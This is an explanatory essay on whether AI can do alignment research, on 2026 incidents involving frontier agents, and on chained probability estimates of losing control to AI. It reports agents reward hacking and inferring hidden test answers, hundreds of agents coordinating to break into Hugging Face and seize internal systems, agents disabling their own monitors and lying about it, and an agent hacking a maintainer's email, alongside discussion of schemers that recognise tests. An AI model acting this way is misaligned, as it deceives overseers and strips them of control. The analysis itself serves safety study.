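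OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because its tests showed that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol. But some of that evidence comes from simulated coding tasks in which OpenAI's monitor identified misconduct from the chain of thought, which has become harder to monitor. If Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating evidence than Sol's, the monitor might flag Astra less often even if it misbehaved just as much. This may not explain the whole difference, but it makes the halving of serious flags weaker evidence that Astra behaves better.

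Chan and colleagues note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. In an intelligence explosion, several more generations might arrive before developers found out why.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Scott Alexander's optimistic argument depends on AI systems solving such problems quickly enough. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have begun testing whether they can. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced specific faults such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two later experiments compared AI agents with human researchers.

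Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem that resembles the supervision of a superintelligence. A weak model has to train a stronger one, although the weak model often gets the answers wrong. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (score achieved − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

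The strong model's best score is its score after training on the correct answers. Suppose the weak model scores 60% and the strong model's best score is 80%. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, presents its experiment as a test of whether AI can help alignment research keep up with AI progress. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

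The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming, and one failed on programming. When they applied another leading method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's knowledge.

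The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, the most common answer was often correct, so the agents chose it and ignored the weak model. They also worked out some of the hidden test answers from how the score changed when they altered their submissions. The researchers caught these tricks, but to do so they had to understand more about the task than the score measured.

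In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a broader experiment. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. The agents invented training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single chip, and built on the ones that raised the model's safety scores. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

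The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best-scoring methods also improved results on safety tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods had to pass a check for lost capability, but it could reliably catch only score drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

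For comparison, 28 human researchers with AI safety experience spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for mitigating seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%.

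Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, mainly because the humans could not see their results and try again, while the agents had two days to drop ideas that failed and refine those that worked. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

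The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly the result of luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by three percentage points, the highest score would still be about eight points too high. The tests on unseen benchmarks make it unlikely that luck explains the whole result, but the comparison is still unequal. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people decide what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

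Even so, when Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, those runs did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a developer could afford many of them.

A final experiment more closely resembled an intelligence explosion. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit used for the final score.

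These results support Alexander's argument for tasks where people can measure success. Chen and colleagues warn that there may be no test for some dangerous failures because nobody has seen them yet. Others might appear only after days of work, so agents would get feedback on alignment more slowly than on capabilities. In a fast explosion, safety research could fall behind as a result.

Cheating could also become a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, usually because an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became the reported method for any failure. But the agents made little effort to hide their cheating, and a system more strongly driven to raise its score might make more.

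### From systems people can check to systems they cannot

In all these experiments, the researchers had some way to check the results. They had tests for deception and knew the correct answers to the weak model's questions. People supervising a superintelligence would often have no such tests or answers.

However, developers might not need to go directly from today's models to a superintelligence. As with a chain of overseers, they could advance in small steps and check at each one whether their methods still worked. Some findings have already held after a step of this kind. The agents' methods worked on larger models, Sonnet 5 improved a model more capable than itself, and Astra did better than the less capable Sol on most tests of conduct. Researchers have also studied reward hacking in models too weak to do much damage. If other dangerous tendencies appear early and grow gradually, developers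 will have many chances to learn how to correct them.

The weak-to-strong experiment is also encouraging because it imitates the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. A weaker model trained a stronger one, which still learned to perform almost as well as if it had been given the correct answers. Something similar might work when the supervisors are human.

But the agents found that method by submitting as many attempts as they liked and receiving a score for each one, based on the correct answers. Nobody could give them such scores for the most important questions about a superintelligence, such as whether a plan that no human understands is safe. The experiment therefore shows that AI systems can find good methods of supervision when their attempts are scored against correct answers. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution found on problems with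 known answers would transfer to problems without them, but their own attempts at much smaller transfers had mixed results.

The steps researchers have tested were also small. Sonnet 5 and the early version of Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on an index of AI capabilities. A method could work over many such steps and then fail when a new ability made an old safeguard useless. Astra's greater control over its reasoning might be such an ability.

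The strongest reason for doubt is that a capable system might behave well only because it could not yet get away with misbehaving. Suppose developers think a system is equally likely to be aligned or scheming, and that an aligned system would pass every test. If a schemer failed to recognise half of its tests and misbehaved in a tenth of the unrecognised ones, it would fail 5% of all tests. It would have only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 independent tests, so a perfect record would almost rule out scheming. But if a schemer recognised every test and therefore passed them all, a perfect record would leave the probability of scheming at 50%, however many tests the developers ran.

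Current models are probably somewhere between these extremes. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in at most around half of Apollo's samples, but a model can notice a test without writing that down. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, each extra test will provide less evidence while mistakes become more serious. Developers might make tests more realistic or examine a model's internal activity, but they would have to show that those methods also worked on systems more capable than any they had studied.

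Good behaviour may not carry over from individual AI agents to teams, even if no agent is scheming. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. An intelligence explosion would depend on very large teams working on problems nobody had tried before, so a developer that had tested each agent separately might still be surprised by what they did together.

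The experiments are therefore much better evidence about the next generation of AI systems than about the tenth. At today's pace, developers could repeat them for every generation and see which results still held. During an intelligence explosion, they could do so only if they were willing to pause development until the experiments were finished.

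## What frontier systems and their developers did in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to behave on real networks in ways that researchers had mostly studied in controlled tests, so developers repeatedly had to decide whether to pause. These incidents show how AI systems behave in situations not designed to test their honesty, and how companies behave when pausing has drawbacks for them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

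In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that could not be completed in the intended way. They looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. About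 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they wrongly expected the automated scorer to read a record of their actions and reject any code obtained by cheating. To learn how the scorer worked, they looked for records of other test runs at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on its production systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories.

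OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, which is a more ambitious aim because a way to fool it would help with every task rather than just one. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their instructions, but they joined in because they thought it would help with the cheating and because they tended to help their peers.

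OpenAI had several chances to notice before Hugging Face did:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
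| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and starts containing it |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

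The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to Dubach, the agents' access ended on 13 July. By then the attack was fading, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. OpenAI's monitoring did not help end the attack.

The trouble inside OpenAI continued for another week. On 19 July, agents gained control of a cluster of the company's computers. The same day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the takeover of OpenAI's own systems more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) notes that the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the takeover.

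Stuart Russell calls these events a "significant loss of control" in the Hindustan Times article of the same name. They do not meet the strict definition, since OpenAI could shut the agents down once it knew about them. But for 12 days after the second message board appeared, the people who could have shut them down did not know what was happening. If AI research were moving ten times as fast, 12 days would bring as much progress as four months do today.

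OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the first message board, although other staff had seen it. Better monitoring would not have fixed this, because someone with the authority to act also had to understand the findings.

### Other incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

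According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a Claude agent post malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software, while working on a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email.

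OpenAI's agents also interfered with the systems that monitor them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from early October. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, also switched off security alerts. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code and then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

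In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

### An attempted takeover in miniature, or cheating on a test

Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself. In the summary published with his lectures, he and Wiblin write that the July attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt. The agents broke rules, found allies, divided up the work and seized computers, including some of their developer's. But they did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

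OpenAI gives a more reassuring explanation, attributing the attack to reward hacking under rare conditions, in which very persistent models faced impossible tasks and led each other to cheat. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and people found out and stopped them.

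The two accounts largely agree about what the agents were pursuing in July, because Christiano also traces the danger to training that rewards high scores. They disagree about what the same goal would lead to in a more capable system. Suppose an agent pursues only a high score. It gains by fooling whatever checks its work, whether that is an automated scorer or a person. If people would shut it down for cheating and it is capable enough to stop them, it also gains by stopping them. This puts it in conflict with the people who supervise it, even though it never acquires a desire for power.

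If Christiano is right, more capable agents should increasingly deceive people as well as scorers, interfere with monitoring, and keep the access they gained during a task after it ends. Penalties should make some of them better at hiding this behaviour. If the July attack was instead caused mainly by a badly designed test, such behaviour should become rare once developers remove impossible tasks, repair their scorers and restore the normal safeguards. Any that remains should be tied to a particular task and stop when the task ends.

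Some of the evidence from July favours the reassuring account. Wijk and colleagues studied agents' records and found that at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. But in every explanation the investigators saw, the agent wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

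That last result is encouraging for customers, but it is less informative about an intelligence explosion. Automated researchers would work inside the company, in environments like the one where the attack began, and developers would sometimes need to turn safeguards off there to measure what new models could do.

Events outside the Hugging Face attack give Christiano's account more support. In AISI's test, an agent treated a person as an obstacle, which is one of the two elements he found missing in July. The agent that removed its monitor in October gave a human a false account of what it had done. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes another agent that knew it was not allowed to use the web, found a way around the restriction, and kept developing the workaround after finishing its task. The goal of completing the task does not explain why it continued.

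None of these agents showed ambition to take over, and some of their behaviour could have an innocent explanation. The agent that switched off the alerts, for example, may have taken its instruction about messages too far. The evidence so far suggests that agents' deception of scorers can extend to deception of people, but not that agents seek lasting power.

In the July attack, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others cheat. This fits neither account neatly. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain the behavior. If so, training meant to produce good teammates also led agents to help each other cheat.

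Hugging Face found the agents and stopped them in about two and a half days, but other discoveries took much longer. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. No human had to fight the agent for control, but only because it had stopped long before anyone noticed.

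Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, not hundreds working together. In the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Such a warning requires agents capable enough to cause trouble and careless enough to get caught, and more capable agents might be less careless.

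### Whether developers stop when they should

OpenAI's early decisions were poor. On 27 June, its staff let an evaluation continue after linking it to suspicious activity. The company restarted its tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about before restarting, but the agents found another within a day or two. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

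OpenAI paused training more readily after the attack became public. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on models meant for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month.

In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got round network restrictions and reached a public chatbot while trying to find out who had written a blog post. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this in about 15 minutes and that a human reviewer began examining it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. Detection was much better than in July, and most of the delay came after the human review began. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the model involved.

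Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the best evidence that a developer will stop when it should, because OpenAI gave up a commercially valuable release without waiting for the model to cause harm in public use.

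The delay lasted only several weeks, however. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by mid-November, according to *AI #195* by the blogger Zvi. The delay was long enough if OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, but it achieved much less if the company had only trained the new model to do better on the same tests.

At the end of August, Anthropic said it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. But in February 2026, it had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

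The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But if two companies adopt this policy and are level with each other, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, however dangerous their systems look. The commitment would lapse in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow AI development. He recommended that they admit outside evaluators, coordinate with each other, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that OpenAI would too. By November, OpenAI had brought in evaluators whom Zvi describes as "somewhat embedded".

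Coordination between the companies has been limited. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it would not stop a company from releasing a new model that an auditor had judged unsafe.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to immediately stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He says that intruders with very little skill recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a developer paused during an intelligence explosion, a rival could steal its methods and carry on, so the pause might not reduce the danger.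 He expects the necessary security improvements to take months, possibly a year, and admits that few people share his view.

The argument about theft is a persuasive reason to improve security early. It is less clear that work on algorithms has to stop in the meantime, since a company that stopped alone would risk falling behind. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

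Developers who are willing to pause must also recognise when to do so. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, Christiano says that developers' risk assessment is probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. Anthropic rates the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as "low". That may well be right, but the company was assessing its own product, and it had already acknowledged that earlier audits failed to reveal how badly some of its models could behave. Even if the rating is accurate, it covers only one model, and small risks add up when an intelligence explosion produces many new models in quick succession.

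### How far the incidents can support an estimate

The public knows only about incidents that companies have found and chosen to disclose, so a developer that never searched could report none. Financiarul counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's reporting page, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had discovered three of the four incidents added most recently only in August or September. The small number from later months could mean that its agents now behave better, or that the company has not finished searching its records.

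The rate at which agents misbehave is also hard to estimate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July, and about 700 of them, at most a few percent, attacked Hugging Face. The share was about 58% among agents that used the message board, and more than 90% among the 533 that were active on the board as the attack took off. None of these figures measures the rate in ordinary use. The agents also influenced each other, so the attack is closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones.

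The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to establish this and to check whether a developer's planned remedies would work. In a fast intelligence explosion, a developer might replace the model before finding out what had gone wrong.

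None of these systems was a superintelligence. The agents could not have kept OpenAI from turning off its own computers, so their not taking over is little evidence of what systems that could prevent a shutdown would do. Their misconduct is not strong evidence of eventual disaster either, because developers might correct it before systems become that capable.

The incidents should therefore change an estimate only moderately. Suppose someone began 2026 thinking there was a 50% chance that people would lose control in an intelligence explosion. She might also have thought incidents like these were 90% likely if control was going to fail, and 60% likely if developers were going to learn from their early mistakes and succeed. By Bayes' rule, the incidents should raise her estimate to 60%. Someone who had thought such incidents almost impossible if control was going to succeed should raise her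 estimate much more.

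## Estimates calculated from a chain of steps

Anyone who moves from 50% to 60% because of the 2026 incidents needs a reason for having started at 50%. One way to get a starting figure is to split the feared outcome into steps that must all happen, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

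If there is a 50% chance that a developer builds a misaligned AI system, a 40% chance that such a system escapes, and a 25% chance that nobody can stop it once it escapes, the chance of losing control in this way is 5%.

The method's main attraction is that someone who thinks 5% is too low can say which of the three numbers is wrong, and why. The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, because each must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. The 25% applies only to worlds where a developer has let a misaligned system escape, and such a developer may well be worse than average at dealing with the consequences.

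### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be.

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each of his probabilities assumes that the premises above it are true:

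| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Costly failure: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
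| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%.

Carlsmith's figure for timelines comes from his own forecast of AI progress. He gives an 80% probability that the incentives will be strong, because many useful tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the world. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the same work.

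He thinks full alignment would be very hard, but he puts alignment difficulty at only 40% because a system has to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one, and developers can restrict both those situations and what the system can do. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless a system deliberately hides them, and he is unsure how common such deception would be.

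Once dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, he expects the less responsible developers to deploy them and the others to feel pressure to follow. His main reason for doubting that this would lead to a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is that smaller failures would come first and people would respond to them. The 2026 incidents were smaller failures of this kind, and OpenAI responded to them, though its pauses were short.

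The disempowerment step is uncertain for a similar reason. A very expensive failure might lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But if the damage had been allowed to reach a trillion dollars, that would already show that people were bad at correcting such problems.

Carlsmith asks readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit the premises exactly.

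In May 2022, he raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. He had probably become more pessimistic about control as well as more confident that powerful AI was coming. Even if he had become certain about timelines and incentives, his original numbers for the other four premises would have given only 9.9%.

### The steps that concern control

An intelligence explosion would largely settle Carlsmith's questions about timelines and incentives, and his last premise is about how bad losing power would be, not how likely it is. The other three premises cover alignment difficulty, costly failure and disempowerment. Multiplying his probabilities for these gives 10.4%, about twice his headline estimate.

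This figure is the closest his original report comes to a conditional probability of losing control, but it is probably lower than the one he would give for an explosion. He did not assume that an explosion would happen, and he thinks faster progress would make failures harder to correct and turn a lead of a few months into a larger advantage. If an explosion raised the probability of the disempowerment step from 40% to 80% and left the other steps unchanged, the product would double to about 21%.

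The figure also leaves out losses of control that stop short of disempowerment. Carlsmith describes an AI system with so many backup copies that people could remove it only through an extreme step such as shutting down the internet, and might share power with it instead.

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own figures for the premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records of predicting events. Ten of the twelve individual reviewers gave figures for all three control steps. Their answers are in the table, along with Carlsmith's original ones and the superforecasters' medians:

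| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty | Costly failure | Disempowerment | Three steps multiplied | Overall estimate for 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 64% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 54% | 30% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 28% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 26% | 12% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 21% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% | 10% | 5% |
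| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 58% | 25% | 5% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00015% | 0.00002% |

David Wallace's overall estimate is only 2%, largely because he thought there was a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070. But he was twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith about the three control steps.

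Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith about the difficulty of alignment and the risk of costly failures, but thought people would find it easier to correct the problem. He expected them to have better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems, and he expected no single AI system to dominate. He made exceptions for explosive growth in capabilities and for AI systems that worked together to deceive people over a long period. His 20% estimate for disempowerment is therefore a poor guide to what he would expect in an intelligence explosion.

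The anonymous engineer and the superforecasters were optimistic about different things. The engineer expected early warnings to prevent a trillion-dollar failure, but thought people would almost certainly lose power if one happened. The superforecasters thought such a failure was more likely, but gave only a 5% chance that it would grow until people lost power. Evidence that developers were ignoring early warnings should therefore worry the engineer much more than the superforecasters.

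Nate Soares objected to how Carlsmith divided the problem and used fewer steps in his own estimate. He gave 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty, and 95% for existential catastrophe if both conditions held, which multiply to about 77%. He expected people to respond badly to warnings even if they got any. He also thought few AI systems would be capable enough to cause a disaster but weak enough for people to stop them.

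Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that, in addition to the figures in the table, the superforecasters gave medians of 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 40% for catastrophe. All six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%.

This need not be a mistake, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and the last gives 20% for both. The median for each step is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 9%, 9% and 4%, with a median of 9%. The superforecasters' 0.7% for the control steps may be too low for the same reason.

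They also answered a separate question without using the steps. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, arrived by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. This is six times their headline figure, partly because it assumes AGI arrives and partly because it covers another 130 years.

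Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' view. He found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far success at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. He also regarded the catastrophe premise, on which they differed from him most in percentage points, as largely an ethical question. The answer to that question does not affect the probability of losing control.

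### Ranges in place of single numbers

Multiplying single numbers hides how unsure people are about each of them. Bates, a health economist, tried to correct this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which he entered in a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He based his questions on Carlsmith's premises but took the invention of AGI as given, and he added a question to separate AI systems out of human control from systems that people had deliberately told to do harm.

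Bates multiplied the average answers and got an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. When he asked respondents directly for the overall probability, the average was 23.2%.

He then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had developed to explain why people see no signs of alien civilisations. For each question, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It multiplied the answers to get one possible value for the risk, and repeated this 5,000 times.

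When an estimate is the product of the probabilities of several steps, low probabilities affect it more than high ones. Six steps at 60% each give about 4.7%. Lowering one of them to 10% reduces the estimate to 0.8%. Raising another to 100%, the highest possible value, brings the estimate back up to only 1.3%.

Slightly more than half of the simulated risks were below 3%, so Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not that low. But about one in twenty was at least 50%. His best single estimate was 1.6%.

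The 1.6% depends heavily on how he averaged the simulations. He converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds (the nth root of the product of n numbers), and converted the result back into a probability. This method can give a much lower figure than the ordinary average. If a machine is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of exploding, its overall chance of exploding is the ordinary average, 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

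Commenters on the essay made this objection and calculated that the ordinary average of the simulated risks was about 9.7%. Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine forecasts from different people, and that the spread was more important than any single number. He has a point about combining forecasts, but if the simulations are supposed to represent different worlds we might live in, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average.

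Uncertainty about independent steps does not lower that average at all. When quantities vary independently, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Spreading each step over a range therefore changes the median, and the chance of being in a low-risk world, but not the expected risk. (The 18.7% is higher than 9.7% because the survey averages behind it were themselves averages of odds.)

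The claim that the risk is probably below 3% depends on whose answers Bates used, though not on how he averaged the simulations. When he used the answers of self-described experts, only about 35–40% of the simulated risks were below 3%. The share was similar when he used adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. Both sets of figures imply that the risk is more likely than not above 3%.

#### When the steps move together

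Picking each answer separately also means that a high value for one step doesn't affect the value picked for the next. Bates admits that correlations between the steps would undermine the method.

Suppose control can fail only if a developer deploys a misaligned system, the system gets away from its overseers, and people then fail to stop it. Someone who knows very little might spread each probability log-uniformly from 1% to 100%. This means that a value between 1% and 10% is as likely as one between 10% and 100%. Each step then has a median of 10% and a mean of

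(1 − 0.01) / ln(100) ≈ 21.5%

If the steps are independent, the median of the product is 0.1% and its mean is 0.215³, or about 1%.

Now suppose that all three depend on the same unknown fact, namely how hard it is to control a very capable AI system. To take the extreme case, let them always have the same value, x. Each step, considered alone, is exactly as uncertain as before. The median of the product is still 0.1%, but its mean is now the mean of x³:

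(1 − 0.01³) / (3 × ln(100)) ≈ 7.2%

The expected risk is about seven times as high, even though the estimates for the individual steps are unchanged. There is only a 15% chance that x is above 50%, but those cases account for seven-eighths of the expected risk.

The steps in an intelligence explosion would probably be correlated, though not perfectly. A system that could deceive its developers during testing might use the same skill to evade monitoring and then to resist correction. A developer careless enough to deploy it might also be slow to shut it down. But stopping an escaped system would depend partly on governments and on other companies' security, which have little to do with how the developer trained it. On these made-up ranges, the expected risk would be between 1% and 7%. Someone who reported only the median would give 0.1% whether the expected risk was 1% or 7%.

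The median is more useful for judging which kind of world we probably live in, while the mean is more useful for deciding how much to spend on insurance. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which would be extremely valuable, because a policy designed for the average might be wrong in both cases. A government might ban fast AI development if the risk is high, despite the drawbacks, and do little if it is low.

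Bates looked for the steps that best distinguished safe simulated worlds from dangerous ones. Among the steps concerning an out-of-control system, the most informative was containment, meaning whether people could stop a misbehaving AI system before it disempowered humanity. Simulated worlds where they had at least a 60% chance of doing so were very likely to be safe. Containment also accounted for almost all of the difference between his two groups. The self-described experts gave a 76% chance that containment would fail, compared with 57% among all respondents, while the groups largely agreed on the other steps.

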